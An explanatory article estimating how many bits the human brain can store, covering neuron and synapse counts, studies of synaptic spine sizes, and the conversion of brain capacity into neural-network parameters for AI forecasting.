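# How Much Information the Human Brain Can Hold, and What It Implies for AI Timelines

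## What is being estimated, and in what units

The information capacity of the human brain is the amount of information, measured in bits, that its cells and connections can hold. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this figure because it lets them compare a brain with an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The usual comparison matches parameters with synapses, the connections between brain cells. *Hostages* (2026), a paper on whether machines can substitute for human thinking, gives figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the brain and 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters for the largest current networks. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is between 100 and 10,000 times larger.

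The conversion rate between synapses and parameters is a guess. A synapse might hold as much information as several parameters or only a fraction of one, and the brain may also store information outside synapses. A more careful estimate converts cells to bits and then bits to parameters, with a justification for each step.

### The parts of the brain that could hold information

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical impulses, or spikes. As Joe Carlsmith describes in a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, a spike travels down the neuron's axon, a tail-like projection whose branches form synapses with other neurons. At a synapse, the spike can cause the first neuron to release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the second neuron more or less likely to fire. The second neuron typically receives these signals on its dendrites, which branch like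 a tree. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the human total at about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses.

A synaptic weight is how strongly one neuron affects another through the synapse between them. Activity changes these weights, either briefly or lastingly, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Structural plasticity is the making or removal of whole synapses.

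Most excitatory synapses, which push the receiving neuron towards firing, sit on small protrusions from the dendrite called dendritic spines. A spine's size tracks the strength of its synapse and can be measured with an electron microscope. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) describes a reconstruction of a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, in which the largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

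Glial cells are the brain's non-neuronal cells. One type, the astrocyte, has fine branches that contact many synapses. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, are chemicals that alter the responses of many neurons and synapses at once. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy treats other cell types and other chemical signals separately from standard neuron signalling, and his best guess is that they add little to the computation a brain model needs. That guess concerns processing, and a slow chemical change could hold a memory even if modelling it took almost no computation.

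### Bits and states

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Claude Shannon's *A mathematical theory of communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, states that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit, and that N such devices can store N bits. A part with n distinguishable states holds at most log₂(n) bits, which is the exponent x in 2ˣ = n.

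Ten synapses that can each have one of four strengths have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible arrangements. That is 2²⁰, so the synapses hold at most 20 bits, and they hold that much only if every arrangement is equally likely. If the strengths vary independently and have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, from weakest to strongest, each synapse carries 1.75 bits and the ten carry 17.5.

Authors sometimes confuse states with bits. Bartol and colleagues counted 26 distinguishable spine sizes, and log₂(26) is 4.7 bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites their work for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", which would be only 2.2 bits. The error has little effect on the paper's main argument, which concerns processing, but anyone who reused the number would understate capacity by about half. Bytes can cause similar confusion. *Information storage in the brain*, a page by the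 AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a popular estimate of one byte per synapse. One byte is eight bits, so this estimate assumes 256 distinguishable strengths, about ten times as many as Bartol and colleagues found.

### Capacity, stored information and speed

Two figures for "the brain's memory" may measure different things even when their units are right. *Physical capacity* is the number of bits that the distinguishable states of the brain's modifiable parts could hold, whether or not the brain can read them back. *Retrievable capacity* is the number of bits that a network can store and later recover through its own activity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) explains that the two differ because a brain must recover a memory from the spikes of its neurons, whereas an ideal observer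 who could inspect every synapse directly would easily reach the log₂ limit. The paper therefore counts only what a network can store and then retrieve with a small error. *Stored information* is what a particular brain has learned, which may be far less than it could learn.

An artificial network makes these distinctions concrete, because experimenters control everything that goes into it. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens, or symbols, each drawn from a set of 2,048. Each token carried log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so each string carried 704 bits. No rule predicts a random string, so a network can reproduce it only by memorising it. The researchers measured how many bits the trained network saved in encoding the strings, and they increased the number of strings until the total saving stopped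 growing. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter.

Each parameter in that network was a 16-bit number, which gives a physical capacity of about 110 million bits. Training put less than a quarter of it to use. When Morris and colleagues moved to 32-bit numbers, the physical capacity doubled, yet the same network memorised only 27.1 million bits. (Both measurements are lower bounds, since the training method may miss the best possible solution.)

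Suppose someone trains this network on just 1,000 strings. The strings contain 704,000 bits in all, so the network can store at most that much about them, which is under 3% of the 25.1 million bits it can memorise. Before training, it has stored nothing about them, even though all 6.86 million parameters already have values. A parameter count, like a synapse count, limits how much a system could learn but doesn't measure how much it has learned.

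A low measured capacity also doesn't show that a network can hold little, because the network may have had too little training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small trainable add-ons to existing language models. On the largest dataset, several of them scored zero because, after 16,000 training steps, they had not learned any string well enough to pass the threshold for being counted.

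An estimate of stored information also has to allow for compression. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about 2¹⁰⁰. If the model can do the arithmetic, it doesn't need to store the answer separately, and neither does a person who has learned to multiply.

The human brain may be able to hold far more information than it actually stores. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated from people's performance that a normal adult retains around 10⁹ bits. He speculated that the brain's "hardware" capacity far exceeds this, and that the surplus is what lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse to get 2.8×10¹⁵ bits. It claims agreement with Landauer, whose estimate it gives as 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, but his actual estimate is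 nearly three million times smaller than 2.8×10¹⁵. The two figures neither conflict with nor confirm each other, because one is a physical capacity and the other is an amount of stored information.

*Parameter-equivalent capacity* is the number of parameters an artificial network would need to hold as much as the brain. It depends on how many bits each parameter stores, which varies with the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier measurements as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, whereas *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 when networks had to memorise random labels. At these rates, 10¹⁵ bits could correspond to between 2.5×10¹⁴ and 1.25×10¹⁵ parameters.

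Processing speed is measured separately from storage. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s measures how fast a machine works, and total FLOP measures the work in a training run. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, but that figure does not cover memory, which the study lists as a further resource. 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10¹⁵ bits are different quantities that share an exponent by coincidence, which makes them easy to confuse. Storage and computing also differed widely in price in the mid-2010s. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) put a brain's worth of storage at $300 to $3,000 to buy outright, and a brain's worth of computing at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

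### When a change in the brain counts as storage

Most of the physical variation in a living brain is unrelated to memory. A physical variable counts as learned storage if experience sets it, it lasts, and it affects later behaviour.

These conditions are close to the ones that memory researchers apply to the engram, the physical trace of a memory. The German biologist Richard Semon introduced the term more than a century ago. According to *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research*, he required an engram to persist, to be specific to what the animal learned, to reactivate in response to a cue, and to be able to lie dormant in between. A burst of spikes doesn't qualify because it doesn't persist. A genetically fixed protein level may last a lifetime and affect everything the animal does, but it doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't come from experience.

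How long a change in the brain must last to count as stored information depends on the comparison. An artificial network's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so their nearest counterpart in the brain is a change that lasts for months or years.

Some changes in synapses do not store memories. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* divides synaptic change into fluctuations, which are unrelated to any task and degrade memories, and plasticity that compensates for them. Under a microscope, both kinds would look like a spine that has grown or shrunk.

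*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* reviews four tests, proposed by Martin and colleagues, of whether changes in synaptic weights store memories. Learning should change weights detectably, preventing the changes should prevent learning, disrupting them afterwards should erase the memory, and imposing the same changes on an untrained animal should create the memory. By far the most evidence comes from experiments that prevent the changes. Very little comes from the last test, which is the most demanding because creating a memory by changing synapses alone would show that they are sufficient to hold it. The case for counting synapses is therefore strong, but it does not rule out other stores alongside them.

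A variable that meets all the conditions still adds its full number of bits only if it is independent of the variables already counted. Weisstein's *Joint Entropy* gives the rule that the information in two variables together equals the information in the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known. Suppose two variables each have four equally likely states. Together they hold 4 bits if they are independent and 2 bits if the second always copies the first. If the second has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise takes one of the four states at random, they hold about 3.5 bits.

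Bartol and colleagues measured both the volume and the surface area of each spine head, and found that one accounted for 99% of the variance in the other. Crediting a synapse with 4.7 bits for volume and another 4.7 for area would therefore count nearly the same information twice. Synapses can also duplicate one another. When one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite, the two spines were almost the same size, so the pair held little more information than one synapse would. There were only ten such pairs among the 449 synapses in the block, so treating each pair as a single store would lower the total by about 2%.

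### The chain of factors

Put together, these definitions give the estimate a simple form:

Capacity in bits = (synapses × bits per synapse × fraction usable) + other stores

Parameter-equivalent capacity = capacity in bits ÷ bits per parameter

The popular calculation that AI Impacts describes uses only the first two factors. With 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, it yields 180 to 320 terabytes. The same page lists possible errors: a synapse may hold more or less than a byte, some synapses may store nothing, synapses are not entirely independent, and information may also be stored outside synapses. It also quotes published guesses ranging from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes, a factor of 2,500.

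The fraction usable, the easiest factor to forget, has to account for synapses that store nothing or duplicate others, and for bits that a microscope could distinguish but the network cannot recall. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* makes the first point, noting that the brain is highly redundant and that having a great many synapses does not show that all of them contribute to memory. The "other stores" include whatever neurons, glia and chemical signals hold outside synaptic weights, as well as the information stored in which neurons are connected, which Knoblauch and colleagues count separately from weight.

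For example, if the brain has 2×10¹⁴ synapses that store 4.7 bits each, all of them usable, and no other stores, its capacity is 9.4×10¹⁴ bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that corresponds to 2.6×10¹⁴ parameters, or 2.6×10¹³ if only a tenth of the capacity is usable. This conversion mixes two different measures, because 4.7 bits is what an observer could read from a spine, while 3.6 bits is what a network memorised per parameter. If we count physical states on both sides, a 16-bit parameter holds 16 bits and the brain's full capacity corresponds to about 5.9×10¹³ parameters.

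Forecasters want the result because it suggests how large an artificial network might have to be to hold what a person can learn. Early forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil emphasised the date at which computers would match the brain's hardware. Both men recognised the basic objection that hardware does nothing without the right software. In machine learning, training produces the software, and Carlsmith points out in his study for Open Philanthropy that the compute needed to train a system is related to the compute needed to run it, since training means running it many times. A larger network generally takes more compute to run, so an estimate of its size helps forecasters estimate when anyone could afford to train it.

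Carlsmith compares using brain estimates to planning a bridge with only one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but far fewer might do. A count of the brain's bits has the same limit, because a network that stores information more efficiently, or has less to learn, might match a person's abilities at a fraction of the size.

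## How many neurons and synapses the brain has

Researchers estimate the number of neurons and synapses in a human brain by counting a small sample and scaling up. Small differences in method can change the estimate severalfold.

### Counting neurons

The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator, which *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* and *All brains are made of this* describe. Researchers break up preserved brain tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and scale the counts up to the full volume. A stain for NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, shows which nuclei came from neurons. It misses a few types of neuron, but these are too rare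 to affect the total much.

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) applied the method to the brains of four men and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons. Estimates based on earlier studies of separate brain regions had ranged from 75 to 125 billion.

Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that four brains are a small sample. His 95% confidence interval for the average number of neurons in men is 73 to 99 billion. This is the sample mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation (8.1 billion), n is the number of brains and t is 3.182 for a sample of four. The margin is about 13 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion.

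The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their count up in proportion to weight would give 79 billion. But among the women, heavier brains didn't have more neurons, and the second-lightest brain had the most. Roberto Lent worked on the 2009 study, and his group also counted the women's neurons. He defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025), though he too recommends using it cautiously.

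This dispute matters less for memory than it might seem, because most neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain where the average neuron has few synapses. BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, cites Azevedo's study for the breakdown of 80.2% of neurons in the cerebellum, 19% in the cerebral cortex, and 0.8% elsewhere. That puts about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, but this number is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

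### Counting synapses under the microscope

Dissolving tissue destroys synapses, so researchers have to count them in place. The most complete attempt covers the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. In *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) sampled the brains of five young men who had died without neurological disease.

To measure the volume of the neocortex, the researchers cut each brain into slices, laid a grid of points over them and counted the points that fell on cortex. They then took eight small blocks of tissue per brain, two from each of four regions, and cut these into sections 50 to 90 nanometres thick for the electron microscope. A large synapse extends through more sections than a small one, so counting every synapse visible in a section would over-represent large ones. To avoid this, they compared neighbouring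 sections and counted a synapse only if it appeared in one and not the other.

Preparing the tissue shrank it by 22%, which packed the synapses closer together. After correcting for this, the team found about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre and 165 trillion (1.65 × 10¹⁴) in the whole neocortex, or 6,940 per neuron.

Their earlier report, *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), estimates 164 trillion synapses and examines two sources of error. One is the delay between death and preservation. In five large animals, a two-day delay lowered synaptic density by 3.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. The other is the small number of tissue blocks sampled. The five men's totals had a standard deviation of 17% of the mean, but imprecise sampling accounted for 66% of the variance. The remaining variance reflects real differences between the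 men, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean.

*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) gives a total of about 150 trillion synapses. Pakkenberg also co-wrote Tang's 2003 paper, so this is probably not an independent count.

### The reconstructed cubic millimetre

In a newer method, researchers image every section of a block of tissue, and software traces the cells and finds the synapses. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), used this method on a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. The software found 149.9 million synapses in the sample of 1.05 cubic millimetres.

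People checked a selection of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, which make the receiving neuron less likely to fire. About 3% of its detections were false. After adjusting for these errors and for synapses assigned to the wrong type, the team estimated 152.8 million synapses, or 146 million per cubic millimetre, about half of Tang's density.

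Other published synaptic densities are higher than Tang's. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, and *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) found 956 million in people aged 74 to 90. Tang's figures imply a neocortical volume of about 590,000 cubic millimetres. At that volume, the two densities give totals of about 390 trillion and 560 trillion synapses.

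| Source of the density | Synapses per mm³ | Total for the neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 146 million | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tang and colleagues | 280 million | 1.65 × 10¹⁴ |
| *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* | 660 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* | 956 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Rounder inputs give similar totals. With 500,000 cubic millimetres of cortex, a density of 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre gives 0.75 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and a density of 500 million gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴.

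### Why the densities differ

Missed synapses explain part of the gap between the reconstruction and Tang's count. Shapson-Coe and colleagues report 152.8 million synapses, but applying the software's published error rates directly to the raw detections gives nearly 180 million. Even the higher count gives a density of only about 170 million synapses per cubic millimeter.

The sample also ran from the surface of the cortex down into the white matter, which consists largely of long-distance axons and has few synapses. If a fifth of the volume were white matter, 180 million synapses would mean about 214 million per cubic millimetre of grey matter, where the cell bodies and most synapses are. (The one-fifth is only an illustration.)

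A measured density will be too high if the tissue has shrunk and too low if it has swollen. Cutting compressed the reconstructed sample by 28% in one direction, which would have made its density almost 40% too high without a correction. Tang's density would have been 28% too high without a correction for shrinkage. An error in either correction would carry over into the total.

The patient's epilepsy or its treatment might have altered her cortex, although the tissue looked normal under a light microscope. Her sample had about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, roughly a third fewer than earlier studies had found in human temporal cortex. A small sample from one person isn't enough to tell whether that density is typical.

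Using the ratio of synapses to neurons instead of the density avoids most of these problems. Compression changes both counts per cubic millimetre by the same factor, and white matter adds few of either. The reconstruction has about 9,500 synapses per neuron, which gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses for a cortex with 16 billion neurons. This is close to Tang's total despite the twofold difference in density. The averages of 10.2 and 21 billion cortical neurons would give 1.0 and 2.0 × 10¹⁴. The calculation assumes that the woman's ratio is typical, but it suggests that the low density is a poor reason to halve the estimate for the whole cortex.

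*Ultrastructural heterogeneity of layer 4 excitatory synaptic boutons* reports an average of 2.37 million synapses per cubic millimetre in one layer of temporal cortex from six patients. This density is too low to apply to the whole cortex. Across the neocortex, it would imply fewer than 100 synapses per neuron, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues found 2,743 neurons with at least 3,000 synapses each in their sample.

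### The mistake of multiplying by 86 billion

Neurons in the neocortex have an average of 7,000 synapses each. A 2005 article by Drachman, quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, popularised this figure and applies it to 20 billion neocortical neurons, which gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. A common shortcut applies the neocortical average to all 86 billion neurons in the brain and gets 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, more than four times as many. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* uses this shortcut to reach its estimate of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits.

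(The same passage also contains a slip of its own. It puts the cortex at 0.15 quadrillion synapses, "or about a trillion" per cubic centimetre, which would make the cortex only 150 cubic centimetres in size. Tang's figures imply 590.)

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* traces how the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron came to be applied to the whole brain and explains why it doesn't fit. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, tiny neurons in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses each. According to BioNumbers, the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons in about 10% of the brain's mass. If we count each synapse once, at the neuron that receives it, and generously allow ten per granule cell, all 69 billion have about 7 × 10¹¹ synapses, less than half a percent of Tang's neocortical total.

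The cerebellum also contains Purkinje cells, which are far larger than granule cells and can each receive up to 200,000 synapses. Researchers who count cells treat them as negligible because they are so rare, but they could have more synapses in total than the granule cells. If one cerebellar neuron in a thousand were a Purkinje cell with the maximum number of synapses, the cerebellum would have 69 million Purkinje cells with 1.4 × 10¹³ synapses, about 8% of the neocortical total. It would need more than 800 million Purkinje cells at that maximum to match the neocortex. This estimate is rough because it omits the cerebellum's other types of neuron.

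The remaining 0.8% of the brain's neurons, about 700 million cells, would add 7 × 10¹² synapses if each had 10,000. Adding these allowances to Tang's 1.65 × 10¹⁴ gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain.

AI Impacts got its range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by scaling up from an estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in the neocortex. The neocortex takes up around 80% of the brain's volume, which gives a multiplier of about 1.3, and uses around 44% of its energy, which gives about 2.3. The upper end of the range would require 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses outside the neocortex, and it is hard to see which cells would receive them. Energy use also depends on how often neurons fire, so it is weak evidence of where the synapses are.

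### Age and differences between people

The number of neurons changes little in adulthood. Pakkenberg and colleagues found a difference of less than 10% between the ages of 20 and 90, and a larger difference between the sexes than between ages. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports no sex difference in the three cortical studies it covers, but reports differences of 100% or more between individuals within each study. One healthy person could have 12 billion cortical neurons and another 24 billion.

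Someone with twice as many neurons as another person doesn't necessarily have twice as many synapses, since the number of synapses per neuron can also vary. Synapse totals differed by much less than a factor of two among Tang's five men, but the men were all young, and five people are too few to show the full range.

Synaptic density changes much more during childhood than in adulthood. The 1979 frontal cortex study found that newborns already had densities in the adult range. Density then rose to about 50% above the adult mean at age one or two, fell between the ages of 2 and 16, and declined slightly in old age. A young child can therefore have more densely packed synapses than an adult while knowing far less.

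### The range the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that a typical adult brain has 1 to 4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, with 2 × 10¹⁴ a reasonable central estimate. The low end is based on the density of the single reconstructed sample, and the high end on the density assumed in the network model, 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Applying the 1979 density to the entire neocortex would push the total towards 6 × 10¹⁴, but that study covered only frontal cortex, whereas Tang's team sampled all four major regions.

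The often quoted upper limit of 10¹⁵ synapses is much harder to defend. If most of them were in the neocortex, their density there would have to be nearly 1.7 billion per cubic millimetre. Mouse cortex, where neurons are nearly ten times as dense as in the human sample, has only about 1 billion, according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*.

The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of about four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. This can explain very little of the 2,500-fold spread among published guesses at the brain's memory capacity.

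## How many bits one synapse can hold

Noise limits how many bits a synapse can hold. If experience could set a synapse's strength with perfect precision, the synapse could have unlimited different strengths. In practice, the same experience can leave two synapses with slightly different strengths. To count the strengths that carry information, researchers need to know how widely strengths range and how much of the variation is noise.

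### Pairs of synapses with the same history

Bartol and colleagues measured the noise using the pairs of synapses that one axon sometimes makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair receive the same incoming spikes and sit on the same neuron, so if activity determines strength, they should end up equally strong. Any difference between them indicates imprecision.

Their block of rat hippocampus came from the CA1 subregion and measured 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres. It contained 287 complete spines and ten pairs, and tissue from two more rats added seven pairs. The researchers excluded a group of three synapses that shared one swelling of the axon, because competition for neurotransmitter might have affected their sizes.

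Each pair's coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of its two spine-head volumes divided by their mean. The median CV was 0.083. Pairs of small spines matched as closely as pairs of large ones, which is surprising because small synapses fail to release neurotransmitter more often and should be harder to adjust precisely.

When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the two spines had a CV of 0.39 and were no more alike than spines picked at random.

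### From 17 pairs to 4.7 bits

The next step is to work out how many sizes fit into the range if noise is to leave them distinguishable. Bartol and colleagues assumed that spines with the same history scatter around their proper size in a bell curve. They gave each size an interval extending z standard deviations to either side, with z = 1.015, which covers 69% of the curve. Each size is then larger than the one before by a factor of 1 + 2·CV·z. Over the 60-fold range of volumes, the number of sizes is

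N = log(60) / log(1 + 2·CV·z)

With a CV of 0.083, each size is about 17% larger than the last, which gives the team's 26 sizes and 4.7 bits.

The number of bits changes slowly with the inputs, because halving the number of sizes removes only one bit. Doubling the CV to 0.166 leaves 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits, and a CV of 0.39 leaves 7 sizes, or 2.8 bits. Doubling the range to 120-fold adds 0.2 bits.

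The 69% criterion is a choice, borrowed from research on perception. At 76%, the team found 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, and at 95% the formula gives about 14 sizes and 3.9 bits. At 69%, noise pushes 31% of spines into a neighbouring size's interval, and the 4.7-bit figure doesn't account for these errors. If all 26 sizes are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both sides, the loss under Shannon's theory is 1.2 bits, which leaves 3.5.

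### Counting only the sizes that occur

Some members of the same team later revised the method. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues point out that the 2015 formula fills the whole range with evenly spaced sizes, even where no spine exists. The formula is also sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from an earlier CA1 study raises the count from 26 sizes to 39.

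For the new method, they sorted all 288 spine heads in the same CA1 block by volume (one more than they counted in 2015). The first bin held the smallest spine and every spine whose CV with it was below the median CV of the ten matched pairs. The smallest remaining spine started the next bin, and so on. This produced 24 bins, and the very large spine would add only one more.

Samavat and colleagues used a median CV of 0.12. Most of the increase from 0.083 may come from a different convention for calculating standard deviation. They divide by N − 1 instead of N, which makes the result √2 times as large when there are two values, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117.

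If all 24 sizes were equally common, each synapse would hold log₂(24) = 4.6 bits. They weren't; one bin held 36 of the 288 spines. Shannon entropy accounts for this by averaging log₂(1/p) over the spines, where p is the fraction of all spines that are in the same bin as a given spine. The result was 4.1 bits, as much as 17 equally common sizes would hold. Samavat and colleagues give 4.1 and 4.6 bits as lower and upper bounds.

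Terrence Sejnowski, a senior author of both studies, said in the Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) that the brain can store ten times more information than researchers had thought. The measurements don't support that figure. Even compared with a synapse that stores only one bit, the increase is less than fivefold, and the new estimate is slightly lower than the 2015 estimate. The press release also gives 4.1 to 4.6 bits for each of the 24 size categories, but the paper gives that range for each synapse.

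Both calculations rest on very few pairs. Bartol and colleagues reply that 17 randomly chosen pairs would match as closely only once in 5,000 tries. That is good evidence that the pairs match, but weaker evidence of how closely. Samavat and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling their data and got a CV of 0.12 ± 0.046 and 24 ± 5.4 sizes, which is a range of only about 0.4 bits either way. A bigger concern is that all the pairs came from one small region of the rat brain.

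### Synapses outside CA1

Synapses elsewhere in the hippocampus appear to hold less. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the 2015 formula to the dentate gyrus, where most signals from the cortex enter the hippocampus. They also tested the effect of long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength that neuroscientists use as a model of learning. In two rats, they sent bursts of electrical pulses into the incoming axons on one side of the brain, which strengthened responses there by an average of 41%. After 30 minutes, they preserved the tissue and compared the two sides.

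On the unstimulated side, ten pairs had a median CV of 0.46 and the spines covered a 73-fold range, which gives 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. On the stimulated side, eight pairs had a median CV of 0.26 and the range was 236-fold, which gives 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. The difference in CV was not statistically significant, but it accounts for most of the gain, since the formula gives only about 3 bits with the wider range and the unstimulated side's CV.

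In the preprint *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues applied the newer method to the dentate gyrus and added tissue preserved two hours after stimulation. They found 2 bits per synapse without stimulation, 3 bits 30 minutes after stimulation and 2.7 bits after two hours.

The increase doesn't necessarily mean that LTP raised the capacity of individual synapses. Both methods infer capacity from the sizes spines happen to have when the tissue is preserved. Synapses that reached new sizes after stimulation may have been able to reach them all along, in which case measurements of unstimulated tissue underestimate their capacity.

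A third approach covers many more brains and doesn't need pairs. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published means and standard deviations of spine sizes from several mammals, including humans, mostly from the cortex and hippocampus. They assumed that the sizes follow one of three standard skewed distributions and calculated the entropy. This calculation requires a resolution, the smallest difference in size that counts. They derived it from a model of actin, the protein that forms a spine's internal skeleton. Actin filaments constantly gain and lose segments, which the model treats as random.

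For spine volumes with a mean of V cubic micrometres, the resolution is 0.226 × V^(5/6), and the maximum entropy is log₂(2.718 × V / resolution). If the mean is 0.1, the resolution is 0.033 and the maximum entropy is log₂(8.2), or about 3 bits. This example assumes noise equal to a third of the mean volume, which is four times the coefficient of variation that Bartol and colleagues measured.

Karbowski and Urban found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across their data on spine volumes and surface areas. Their figure for spine volume in the rat hippocampus was 2.7 to 2.8 bits, so the method probably explains much of the gap with CA1. Changing the assumed noise by half can change the entropy by as much as 40%. Spines in the cerebellum, which has relatively few of the brain's synapses, were much further below their theoretical maximum because they are nearly uniform in size.

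| Source | Synapses | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat CA1 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat CA1, same block | 24 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| Bromer and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, unstimulated | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Bromer and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after LTP | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, unstimulated | 5 to 6 | 2.0 |
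| Samavat and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after LTP | 10 | 3.0 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, 2 hours after LTP | 8 | 2.7 |
| Karbowski and Urban | Several mammals, mostly cortex and hippocampus | 4 to 10 | 1.9 to 3.4 |

### How much of the variation reflects experience

The 2015 formula gives a positive number of bits even when spines match no better than chance, a weakness that is easy to miss in the sensitivity test. It gives 2.8 bits for a CV of 0.39, which is the chance level. In the dentate gyrus, the unstimulated pairs that Bromer and colleagues measured had a median CV of 0.46, the same as random pairs, and the formula still gave 2.7 bits per synapse. A measure of stored information should be zero if a synapse's history has no effect on its size.

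One rough alternative is to compare the two spreads. In CA1, a shared history cuts the typical variation from 0.39 to 0.083, a factor of 4.7. If the two spreads have similar shapes on a logarithmic scale, history determines about log₂(4.7) = 2.2 bits of a spine's size. (It is a coincidence that 4.7 is also the number of bits in the original estimate.)

For the unstimulated dentate gyrus, the same comparison gives zero bits, which is probably too low. Bromer and colleagues note that neurons there fire rarely and that their spikes travel poorly back into the dendrites. Two synapses from the same axon may therefore share less history than they would in CA1. If so, their sizes could differ because their histories differed, and comparing them is a poor way to measure precision.

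Entropy can't separate learned variation from noise either. Karbowski and Urban found more entropy in spine length, 4 to 5 bits, than in volume. But the matched pairs in CA1 did not have similar neck lengths, so much of the variation in length may be unrelated to the synapse's past activity.

### Size as a stand-in for strength

None of these teams recorded the strengths of the synapses they measured. They relied on earlier experiments showing that a larger spine head tends to go with more receptors, a higher chance of neurotransmitter release and a stronger effect on the receiving neuron. The CA1 pairs also matched in the number of vesicles, or packets of neurotransmitter, waiting near the membrane to be released, so the match in spine size is less likely to be a quirk of one side of the synapse.

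Even when size and strength are correlated, synapses of the same size can differ in strength. If strength varies by 30% around the value that size predicts, that variation combined with the measured variation in size gives a CV of 0.31. The formula's estimate then falls to about 8 levels, or 3.1 bits. The 30% is only an illustration, but it shows that strength can be much less precise than size.

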